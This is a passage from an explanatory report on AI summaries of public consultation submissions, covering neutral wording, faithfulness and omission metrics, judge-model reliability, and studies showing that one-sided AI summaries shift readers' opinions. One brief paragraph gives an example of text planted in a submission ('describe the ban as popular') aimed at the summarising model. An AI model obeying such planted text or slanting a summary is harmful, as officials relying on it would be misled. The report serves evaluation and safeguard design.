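The note belongs next to the question it affects. If the hospitals' point appears in an appendix, a regulator who reads only the section on exemptions will miss it, much as a reader of the Iraq estimate could miss the doubts about uranium.

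### Keeping the summary short

Under the combined rule, most small positions appear only in the attached list, so the summary doesn't defeat its purpose by describing every one at length. The note above has fewer than 50 words. Ten like it would fill about a page and take the regulator two or three minutes to read, a small burden compared with having to amend the ban after an air ambulance has been grounded. The notes also need not obscure the main result. ODNI wants the main message at the front and significant contrary information acknowledged, and a summary of submissions can do both.

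Each additional note does take attention from the others, so whoever marks the material points should be strict. They should mark a point only if they can complete the sentence "If this is right, the regulator should consider ..." with a change to the decision. For the hospitals, the sentence can end with "adding an exemption", but for the car park, no ending would concern night flights. This test also filters out trivial objections that an opponent might send in by the dozen to bury the important ones.

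Related points can share a note. If the police want an exemption for their helicopters and a transplant service wants one for flights carrying organs, a single note can list each exemption and who requested it. If thirty separate material points remain after that, the draft probably has serious problems. The summary should then give the number at the start and put the points with the most serious consequences first.

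## Wording disputed claims fairly

A summary can report every material position and still favour one side through its wording. The summariser can't know whether the freight firms' figure of 3,000 lost jobs is right, because that depends on what the firms would do after a ban, but can find out who made the prediction, how they arrived at it and who disputes it.

### Reporting a claim that nobody has settled

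The summary should name whoever makes a disputed claim. "The freight firms predict 3,000 lost jobs" lets the regulator consider what the firms know about the business and what they stand to lose. "3,000 jobs could be lost" reads like the department's own forecast. The name should appear in the same sentence as the claim. If a paragraph opens with "According to the freight firms" and runs on for five sentences, readers will be unsure by the end whose view they are reading.

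The summary should also give the basis of the claim. A figure of 3,000 could come from payroll records, an economic model or a guess. If a submission gives no basis, the assistant can say so, provided it does the same for every side. The opposing claim should appear next to the first one, which is easy if the position list already records the dispute. If no submission disputes a figure, the assistant can report that too, although it does not mean that everyone agrees, since most residents wrote about sleep and may never have seen the freight report. The assistant should not invent an objection and attribute it to "critics".

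Writers often take sides through their choice of verb without noticing. "Shows", "reveals" and "notes" imply that a claim is true. "Admits" also hints at guilt, while "alleges" and "insists" suggest that the claim is doubtful. "Says", "writes", "estimates" and "predicts" are neutral. But loaded verbs are sometimes correct. A summary can say that the hospitals "point out" that the draft has no exemption, because the regulator can check the draft. If a resident accuses an airline of falsifying its noise records, "alleges" is accurate, since nobody has established wrongdoing.

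A good test is whether the writer would use the same verb if the other side had made the claim on the same evidence. OpenAI (2025) similarly says in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, that a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. A developer can test a summarising tool this way by swapping the names of the two sides in the submissions, running the model again and comparing the verbs.

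In the same edition, OpenAI told its models to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless they were quoting or citing a source. Summarisers need that exception so they can quote a resident's strong words while keeping their own wording neutral.

### Correcting a slanted paragraph

Here is a slanted account of the dispute over jobs:

> The freight industry's detailed report shows that the ban will destroy 3,000 jobs. Campaigners allege that this number is too high, but admit that they have no estimate of their own.

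A fairer version would be:

> The freight firms' report predicts that the ban would eliminate 3,000 jobs (page 14). It counts all staff at firms with night flights, including day workers. The residents' health study disputes this method (page 6). Neither document estimates how many jobs depend on night flights alone.

| Slanted version | Fairer version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "detailed" | Deleted | It praises the report, and a detailed report can still use a poor method. |
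| "shows" | "predicts" | Nobody can yet know how many jobs would go. |
| "will destroy" | "would cost" | The ban is only a proposal, and "destroy" is a word for the firms to use. |
| No basis given | "counts all staff ... including day workers" | The regulator can see why the figure may be too high. |
| "Campaigners" | "The residents' health study" | The objection comes from a study, but "campaigners" suggests the 240 form letters. |
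| "allege that this number is too high" | "disputes this method" | The regulator learns what the objection is. |
| "admit that they have no estimate" | "Neither document estimates ..." | The freight firms have no such estimate either. |
| No references | Page numbers | The regulator can check both documents. |

The fairer version is half as long again, mostly because it explains the method. A writer could also slant the same facts the other way, as in "The freight lobby claims that 3,000 jobs would go, but a residents' study exposes the figure as inflated." Correcting that sentence should produce the same fair version.

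### When a submission is wrong

The job figure is disputed, but some claims are demonstrably false. Suppose 12 of the 90 residents who wrote their own letters say the airport handles 200 flights a night, but the average in the airport's published log is 60. The assistant could leave the number out, repeat it without comment, or repeat it and add a marked note.

Leaving out the residents' disputed number keeps the summary short and prevents the regulator from acting on a false number. The summary still includes their main point, that the noise keeps them awake. But the assistant has then made a factual judgement that nobody can see. If the log leaves out cargo flights and the residents are right, the regulator will never find out. Even if they are wrong, the regulator may want to correct the mistake publicly, which it can do only if it knows that people believe it.

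A summary that repeats the claim neutrally would read, "Twelve residents write that the airport handles 200 flights a night." This reports the letters accurately, treats all submitters alike, and avoids relying on the assistant's knowledge, which may be out of date. These are good reasons for the wording when the reader knows the subject or will read the letters. But an official who reads only the summary may copy the number into the reasons for the decision. The attribution gives little warning, because true claims are attributed the same way. A department that has the log and passes on "200 flights" without comment keeps a relevant fact from the official, as the department in *Peko-Wallsend* did.

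With a note, the summary might read:

> Twelve residents write that the airport handles 200 flights a night.
>
> *Summariser's note, not part of any submission: the airport's published log for last year shows an average of 60 flights a night.*

Keeping the note separate from the summary lets the regulator see both what the residents wrote and what the log contains, and makes the note easy to challenge or delete if it is wrong. Writing "Twelve residents falsely claim" would mix reporting with judgement and suggest dishonesty when the residents may have miscounted.

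Notes take up space, and an official may trust them more than they deserve, but the worst problem is selective checking. If the assistant checks the residents' numbers and never the freight firms', every note could be correct and the summary would still be slanted. The assistant should therefore check all the factual claims behind the material points and record those that turn out to be right. A note should rest on a document that the official can open, such as the draft, the statute or the log, and never on the model's training alone.

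A marked note is the best choice for a false claim that could affect the decision. If the claim could not affect the decision, it can stay in the position list with its note, so the omission is at least visible. Either way, the twelve residents still count as supporters of the ban. A prediction such as the 3,000 jobs rarely qualifies for such a note, because no document can prove it false in advance.

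### Measuring slanted wording

A slanted sentence may contain no factual error, so checks for factual consistency will miss it. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, built a benchmark for this problem from 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles, written by 27 models and each meant to be a single sentence. In one example, the human-written summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary of the same article mentions no study and describes "a growing scandal".

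A jury of three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. A summary counted as framed if it presented the event through an identifiable interpretation, for example through evaluative wording, selective emphasis or assigning blame. A linguistics expert also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the jury and the experts was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

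The experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and judged 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct their results. If the jury labels a share $p$ of a model's summaries as framed, the estimated framing rate is

$$FR = 0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1-p)$$

The estimate can therefore never fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, and differences between models shrink to about three fifths of what the jury found. By this measure, 31% of the human-written summaries of health and science were framed, as were about 53% of those of political news. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did in health and science. Smaller models often scored lower, partly because their summaries were too poor to express an interpretation clearly. The comparison with human writers is less certain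 than it looks, because the correction is based on model-written summaries and the jury may make different mistakes on human ones.

The benchmark shows that fluent, factually sound summaries can slant a story, and that this is common enough to check for. It is much weaker evidence of how often a current model would slant a summary of submissions, because the models tested are several generations old and summarised one news article at a time, so none had to treat two opposed texts fairly. The benchmark's label also does not record which side a summary favours.

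A summary of submissions has to preserve the submitters' framing, attribute it to them, and add none of its own. "Ninety residents say that aircraft noise disturbs their sleep" assigns a cause, which can count as framing, but it is what the residents wrote. A framing rate of zero would therefore be the wrong goal for submissions. The benchmark does not distinguish the submitters' framing from framing that the summary adds.

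A department could still use such a jury to decide which sentences a person should reread. At the benchmark's error rates, roughly one in five flagged sentences would be acceptable, and about one in six unflagged sentences would be framed, so someone would still need to read the draft even if the jury flagged nothing.

### Asking both sides

Another way to judge wording is to ask the people who disagree. The question has practical importance in the United States, where the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$. They first keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier $\mathcal{P}$, meaning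 those for which no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Among these they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The condition about the frontier matters because a refusal to answer might displease both sides equally, and equal approval alone would make it neutral.

The study covered 20 disputes over values in American politics, such as abortion and gun control. For each, Stray and colleagues took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered in their usual way. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without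 knowing which model had written it.

The table shows average approval, where 0 means strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
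| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only 0.06 lower than its approval of answers written entirely for its own side. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of the issues. Some of its lead over the usual answers may come from its fixed format, which the usual answers did not have.

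Some strong objections don't show in the averages. On abortion, conservative approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced instead of one-sided. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". An official should not leave out the other side because of that kind of disapproval. Another participant objected that Claude had called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". This is a fair complaint about wording, and a summary should avoid such phrases.

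The study is encouraging about the tone of summaries of submissions, because it found that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same description of their disagreement, even when it gives their opponents equal room. But the participants rated answers to questions and had no source documents to compare them with, so their approval doesn't show whether a summary is faithful. Their ratings of fairness, inclusion of their own view and summary quality were also so closely correlated that they probably reflect one general impression. A summary that left out the hospitals' point could please residents and freight firms equally. The study also excluded purely factual disputes like the one over 3,000 jobs. Stray and colleagues expect that seeking approval from opponents will encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this.

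A department could adapt the method by showing each side the draft and asking a narrower question, "Does this describe your position and reasons correctly?" The residents' group and the freight firms could both answer that within a day or two. The freight firms might well object to the sentence about day workers. The department should then check the wording, but if the firms' report does count day workers, the sentence should stay.

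### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

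The rule suits a summariser well. A model that knows the regulator drafted the ban should not make the case for it sound stronger, but the regulator, or a contractor who builds the tool, may ask it to. Submitters have no say, because they are neither users nor developers. The value of care comes closest to protecting them. It includes attention to the people affected and to professional norms, and the norms of an impartial civil service would rule out a slanted summary. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

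The 2025 edition was written for answering questions and fits summaries less well. It told models to present the strongest arguments for each position, but if a resident's argument is weak, a summary that strengthens it adds something she did not write. It also told them to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which does not make clear how much space to give six hospitals that raise a material point but sent few letters. Where no valid opposing view exists, models were to answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality". That supports correcting the figure of 200 flights, but does not settle whether the correction belongs in the summary or in a separate note.

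Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples, saying their answers are too obvious to help much in difficult cases. He also finds the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged. In the 2025 edition, quoted text had no authority. If a submission contains text addressed to the summarising system, such as "describe the ban as popular", the assistant should treat it as content rather than obey it, and flag it to the official.

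According to Mowshowitz, the constitution that sets out Anthropic's expectations of its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Guidance about character may help a model summarise a letter that no rule anticipated, but it gives a reviewer less to check a sentence against. Anthropic also evaluates Claude for political even-handedness. Stray and colleagues object that this evaluation, like those of OpenAI and Meta, considers only the American divide between liberals and conservatives and does not test how people judge the answers. Residents and freight firms do not divide along that line, so a model could pass the evaluation and still favour one of them.

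A department therefore has to settle these questions in its own instructions to the model. They might read:

The summary writer should report the argument each submission makes, even if they know a stronger one. They should attribute every disputed claim and give its basis, and they should not adapt the wording to the department's policy. If a document in the file contradicts a factual claim, the writer should report the claim unchanged and add a marked note that cites the document.

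If the department publishes these instructions with the summary, submitters can see whether anyone asked the model to favour a side.

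## Measuring whether a summary is faithful

A department that instructs a model to attribute every disputed claim and report every material point still has to check whether the model did so. Checking one draft against 400 submissions by hand can take days, and comparing several models means repeating the work for each. Researchers have therefore developed automatic measures. Most test whether the source supports the statements in a summary, but few test whether anything is missing.

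### From word overlap to single claims

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference is "The hospitals say the draft does not exempt medical flights", which has ten words. "The hospitals say the draft does exempt medical flights" contains nine of them and scores 90%, although it reports the opposite. "Air ambulances could not fly at night, hospitals warn" is correct but scores 20%, because it shares only "hospitals" and "not". ROUGE is also not much use for a new consultation, since nobody has written a reference summary yet.

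Measures based on question answering compare facts instead of words. A program writes questions that the summary answers, such as "How many job losses do the freight firms expect?", then answers them from the submissions and compares the answers. If the summary gives 30,000 and the freight report gives 3,000, the program has found an error. Questions written from the summary can only test what is in it, so to find omissions the program has to write questions from the submissions and try to answer them from the summary, as Padmakumar and colleagues did with news stories.

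An entailment test checks whether the source implies a sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. *CHI* (2026) describes one such test, AlignScore, which uses a model trained in 2023 on 4.7 million examples. In two older tests that *Thomson* (2026) describes, a model reads a news article and one sentence of summary and answers yes or no, so a sentence that makes three claims gets only one verdict. Entailment also works badly for totals, because no single submission implies that 330 of 400 support the ban. A program has to check that sentence against the position list.

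Newer measures split the summary into single claims and check each one, an approach that FActScore established in 2023. "The freight report predicts 3,000 lost jobs and counts day workers" contains two claims. A language model extracts them, finds the relevant passage for each and decides whether the passage supports it. The score is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

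*CHI* objects that a single score hides the type of error, since three wrong names count the same as three wrong numbers. A regulator would care much more about a wrong number of jobs than about a freight firm's misspelt name, so the reviewer needs the list of failed claims as well as the score.

The result also depends on which text the claims have to match. FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used four measures that check claims against outside sources. Claims in a summary of submissions should be checked against the submissions instead. "Twelve residents write that the airport handles 200 flights a night" should pass because the residents did write that, even though the airport's log shows 60. Any note the summariser adds about the log needs a separate check against the log.

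### How consistent current models are

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting invented content, launched a harder version of its public ranking in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's detector scores every summary from 0 to 1, counting any below 0.5 as containing an invention. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed on 3.3% of the articles. Several much more capable models did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each failed on more than 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6%. Failure rates were higher for technical articles and generally rose with length. The longest articles had about 32,000 tokens, roughly a twentieth the length of the half-million-word consultation that the Government Actuary's Department analysed.

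Google's FACTS benchmark is stricter in one respect, because an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a test of answers based on a document, including summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%.

Some of these failures are probably mistakes by the two judge models. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had also rated. People found 68 of the answers unsupported and 252 acceptable (calculated from the published rates).

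| Judge model | Unsupported answers caught | Acceptable answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark itself, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. The best score may therefore be close to the highest these judges would give. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they write unsupported claims.

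*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who did not know who wrote each summary preferred the human one in 66 to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. An official who judges a draft by how well it reads may therefore trust it too much. Developers have released stronger models since, so the human lead may have shrunk.

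### Why a perfect score can hide an omission

A consistency score counts only the claims in the summary, so leaving something out can't lower it. A model can even raise its score by writing less. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and gets the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The company's report fully supports this answer, but the answer gives no reasons. To guard against such answers, FACTS also has its judges decide whether the answer addresses the request. This check would catch a summary that says only that opinions on night flights differ, but probably not a detailed one that leaves out the hospitals.

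To measure omission, the department has to count from the submissions. The position list makes three measures possible:

$$\text{position recall} = \frac{\text{positions reported in the summary}}{\text{positions in the list}}$$

$$\text{submission coverage} = \frac{\text{submissions with a position reported in the summary}}{\text{all submissions}}$$

The third measure is pass or fail. A summary passes only if it reports every material point, because an official who lacks one isn't helped by having nine others.

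Suppose a night-flight summary makes ten claims about the ban, the freight firms' objections and the partial curfew. The submissions support all ten, but the summary doesn't mention the hospitals. The table compares it with a summary that reports only the campaign for the ban, and with one that covers everything but gives the wrong year for the residents' health study. The list here contains the four main positions.

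| Summary | Consistency | Submission coverage | Position recall | Material points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the hospitals | 10/10 | 394/400 (98.5%) | 3/4 | Fail |
| Reports only support for the ban | 10/10 | 330/400 (82.5%) | 1/4 | Fail |
| Covers all four, one wrong date | 9/10 | 400/400 (100%) | 4/4 | Pass |

Ranking the summaries by consistency alone puts the one with the wrong date last, even though the regulator would learn about the medical flights only from that summary.

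Submission coverage is the easiest of these measures to misread. Campaign letters make up 60% of the submissions, so a summary that reports only one of the four positions still covers 82.5%. Counting each distinct text once lowers that to 56.5%, but the summary that omits the hospitals still covers 96.3%. Position recall gives large and small positions equal weight, but it depends on how finely the list is divided. If the second car park is listed as a fifth position, a summary that omits both it and the hospitals scores 3/5. The department should therefore settle the list before anyone sees the draft. For all three measures, a position should count as reported only if a reader of the summary could tell what the submitters want and why.

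Google's researchers use a similar list in the part of FACTS that tests answers to questions about images. People wrote down the essential facts for each question, and a judge model checks whether the answer includes them. A separate check looks for contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts on 67.7% of questions and GPT-5 on 59.9%, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions on 64.7% and Gemini on 58.8%. A department choosing between the two models on one check alone would therefore pick a different model depending on which check it used.

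### Detecting omissions automatically

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. Their method takes one fact, replaces it in the source with a plausible alternative, and measures how much less probable the existing summary becomes. In the hospitals' letters, for example, one could change "emergency medical flights" to "emergency police flights". A language model then reads each version of the letters and calculates how likely it would have been to write the summary. The difference is

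$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the summary $S$, $X$ is the original source and $X'$ is the altered one. If the summary mentions medical flights, it fits the altered letters badly and $\Delta$ is large. If it leaves them out, the change should make little difference.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a given fact. They report how often a method would give a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary without the fact than to a randomly chosen summary with it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Their method reached 76 to 83%, depending on the model, when it averaged over several replacements. The best method that only compares texts reached 64%. A small judge model, asked eight times whether the summary omitted something, reached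 55%, which fits what Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

However, the method's results depend partly on wording. Rewording the fact without changing its meaning also made the summary less probable, and after the researchers corrected for this, the figure fell to between 59 and 62%. The method is therefore not ready to be used to approve summaries for officials. Someone also has to name the fact in advance, so the method can't detect a point that nobody has listed.

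One of the weaker results is relevant to anyone who uses a position list. The same small judge model reached only 62% even when it was told which fact to look for and combined with an entailment test. A specific question helps only if the checker can recognise the answer. The missing facts were often details, such as a quantity or a qualification. A strong current model would probably find it easier to tell whether a summary mentions medical flights at all, but a department should test this before relying on it.

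Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR, which detects omissions in AI summaries of medical records. They trained it on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, so that it could predict which sentences of a record a clinician would include. It then flags any of those sentences that the AI summary does not cover. OmitEHR predicted the clinicians' choices better than a judge model did, and checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

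Hospitals have many old summaries of similar cases, but a regulator may never have consulted on night flights before. A detector that learned from earlier consultations would also learn the habits of the civil servants who summarised them. If those civil servants tended to leave out groups of six, the detector would rate the hospitals' letters as unimportant.

### The deliberation benchmark

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents the largest test of summaries of public opinion. Its researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

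Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six raters for each. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The raters had not contributed to the summarised opinions and did not read them, so if a rater's view was missing, they could not tell whether the model had left it out or nobody in the sample had held it. The ratings measure whether people recognise their own views in a summary, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

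The researchers asked general-purpose models to rate the same material under the same instructions. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They then trained a small judge model to predict the four ratings when given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, using 3,600 of the human annotations for training and the other 900 for testing. Its overall correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Showing the general-purpose models a few rated examples helped somewhat. With examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 for how well a summary reflected the rater's view, compared with 0.50 for the trained judge. The judge also took about 0.03 seconds per rating, while most general-purpose models took more than eight seconds.

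With this judge, the researchers scored 18 models on summaries of between 10 and 300 opinions. GPT-5 Mini scored highest at 0.622 and the smallest Qwen3 model lowest at 0.550, or about 4.0 and 3.4 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off. In a separate test of two models, the order of the opinions made no consistent difference, whereas it did in the parliamentary debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

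To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries scored lower on reflecting the views of people who thought so. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 on the effects of AI. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a gap of 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. Every model showed such a gap.

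The people who felt they were in a minority hardly overlapped with the people whose arguments were unusual. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, and people with unusual arguments often didn't know they were unusual. So a department can't find minority positions just by asking submitters whether they hold one.

The pattern is consistent, but the trained judge produced all of these scores, and it may rate unusual opinions lower because it saw few like them in training. The comparison with random opinions rules out an effect of group size, but not this possible bias in the judge. To settle how much of the gap is real, people would have to rate how well the summaries reflect the unusual opinions.

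### What a correlation of 0.48 permits

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. If two people give different ratings, the judge will correctly predict which is higher about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. Disagreement among raters may explain part of the shortfall, but the researchers collected only one rating for each opinion and summary, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

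This is good enough for comparing systems over thousands of ratings, because random mistakes largely cancel out. A developer could use the judge to narrow twenty prompts to three, then have people compare those. But more ratings won't correct mistakes that always go in the same direction, such as scoring longer summaries too highly.

There is only weak evidence that the judge ranks models as people do. The researchers ranked the five models from the human study by overall score, once using people's ratings and once using the judge's, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.70. A random ordering of the five models would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the researchers ranked the models by how well their summaries reflected people's views.

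A correlation of 0.48 is too weak to justify approving any single summary on the judge's score. Suppose a summary of the night-flight submissions leaves out the six hospitals, and the judge gives it 0.3 for each hospital and 0.6 for each of the other 394 submissions. The average is then 0.0045 lower than if every submission had scored 0.6, a difference about as large as the margin of error on the benchmark's scores. As with the Canadian coverage scores, a low score for one submission is only a reason to reread it.

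The judge also did much worse on two questions outside its training, about phones in schools and flexible work, where its correlations with people's judgments fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on the same annotations, did even worse. A regulator who used either model to judge summaries about night flights would have no reason to expect closer agreement with people.

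### How far to trust judge models

How well a judge model's ratings correlate with human ratings also depends on which people do the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), a judge model rated 1,600 news summaries that both experts and paid online workers had rated. Its correlation with the three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, but its correlation with the five online workers was only 0.03 to 0.07. Each online worker's ratings correlated with the others' at more than 0.6, so the workers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the online workers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

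When a supplier says that its judge agrees with people, a department should ask who those people were. To check material points, it needs raters who know the decision and have read the submissions. The raters in the deliberation benchmark could tell whether a summary reflected their own view, but not what it had left out.

A judge model can agree closely with people overall and still do badly on an important kind of case. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three judge models decided whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. Their correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but under one type of prompt they were only 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did match. A judge of summaries could similarly do well overall because it catches invented claims, yet miss most omissions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that combining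 several people's ratings into one label can make a judge seem as good as a person, or better, when the people disagreed among themselves, as they are likely to do over contested submissions.

Getting the same answer twice from a model judge is not much reassurance either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models and found that very consistent judges often had a severe position bias, meaning their preference depended on the order in which they saw the texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also lists biases towards longer texts and towards the judge's own writing.

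Still, some of these problems have known remedies. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries, and the remaining judges agreed with human raters that the human-written summaries were better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that yes-or-no checklists raise agreement between evaluators, which is a reason to ask about one material point at a time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), partly from Vectara, acknowledges that detectors and judge models still struggle to identify invented content. But according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a judge agreed much more closely with people after reading a few summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. A department could have staff mark the errors in two or three drafts of its own consultation summary and give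 those drafts to the judge as examples.

### A set of checks

No single measure covers invention, omission, false weighting and slanted wording, so a department needs several. It should report each result separately, because an average can hide a failure. The summary that leaves out the hospitals fails, but its average score for consistency, submission coverage and position recall is 91%.

| Check | Who does it | Error it misses |
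|---|---|---|
| Split the summary into claims and compare each with the passage it cites | A judge model, with a person reviewing the failures | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Recalculate every number from the position list | A program | A submission under the wrong position in the list |
| Calculate position recall and submission coverage | A judge model, with a person reviewing doubtful matches | A position that never reached the list |
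| Pass or fail the summary on each material point | A person who knows the decision | A material point that nobody marked |
| Reread some of the original submissions, starting with the rarest types of submitter | A person who has not seen the summary | A point in a submission that nobody reread |
| Ask each side whether the summary describes its position correctly | The submitters | An omission that neither side cares about |

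Claim checking and the calculations take little enough effort to repeat after every revision. The pass-or-fail check on material points should come last, on the final text, because an editor might otherwise delete the sentence about the hospitals while shortening a draft that has already passed.

The department should also test the judge model before using it. Staff can take a summary they know to be complete, make 20 copies that each lack one material point, and mix them with complete versions. They then count how many omissions the judge finds and how many complete summaries it wrongly fails. Even if it finds 18 of the 20 omissions, its true detection rate could be between about 68% and 99%, so a person still has to check the material points.

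## How readers rely on summaries

Checking a summary against the submissions does not show what an official will conclude from reading it. Researchers have studied the effects of summaries mostly on shoppers, search users and readers of online discussions. In their experiments, summaries changed people's opinions, often more than they realised, and influenced people most when they read the summaries before the sources. Fewer experiments have studied officials, and most of those concern predictions or recommendations from a computer.

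### One-sided summaries of balanced sources

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to use only the results on the page, and to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 people saw the results without a summary.

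Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales, for example from harmful to beneficial. Compared with the control group, people who saw a summary of the benefits gave ratings 0.38 points higher on average, and people who saw a summary of the harms gave ratings 0.40 points lower. To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely individual ratings vary:

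$$d = \frac{\text{average with summary} - \text{average without summary}}{s}$$

For attitudes, $d$ was about 0.25 in either direction. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a random person who saw the summary of benefits has a 57% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person in the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. This effect is small, but the gap between readers of the two opposite summaries was about twice as large.

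The table gives $d$ for each outcome, counted as a shift towards the summary's stance.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to consume or use it | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Views on public policy | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The two smallest effects could be due to chance. The difference between benefits and harms could be too, because a direct comparison of the two kinds of summary showed no significant difference in their influence on any outcome.

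These summaries drew only on the page, so they could have passed a factual consistency check. They influenced people by leaving out one side, even though the missing results were on the same page. An official who reads only the summary won't see those results. Summaries can also shift opinions when nobody has asked for a slant, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), which describes a study of chatbots' answers to simple questions about historical events.

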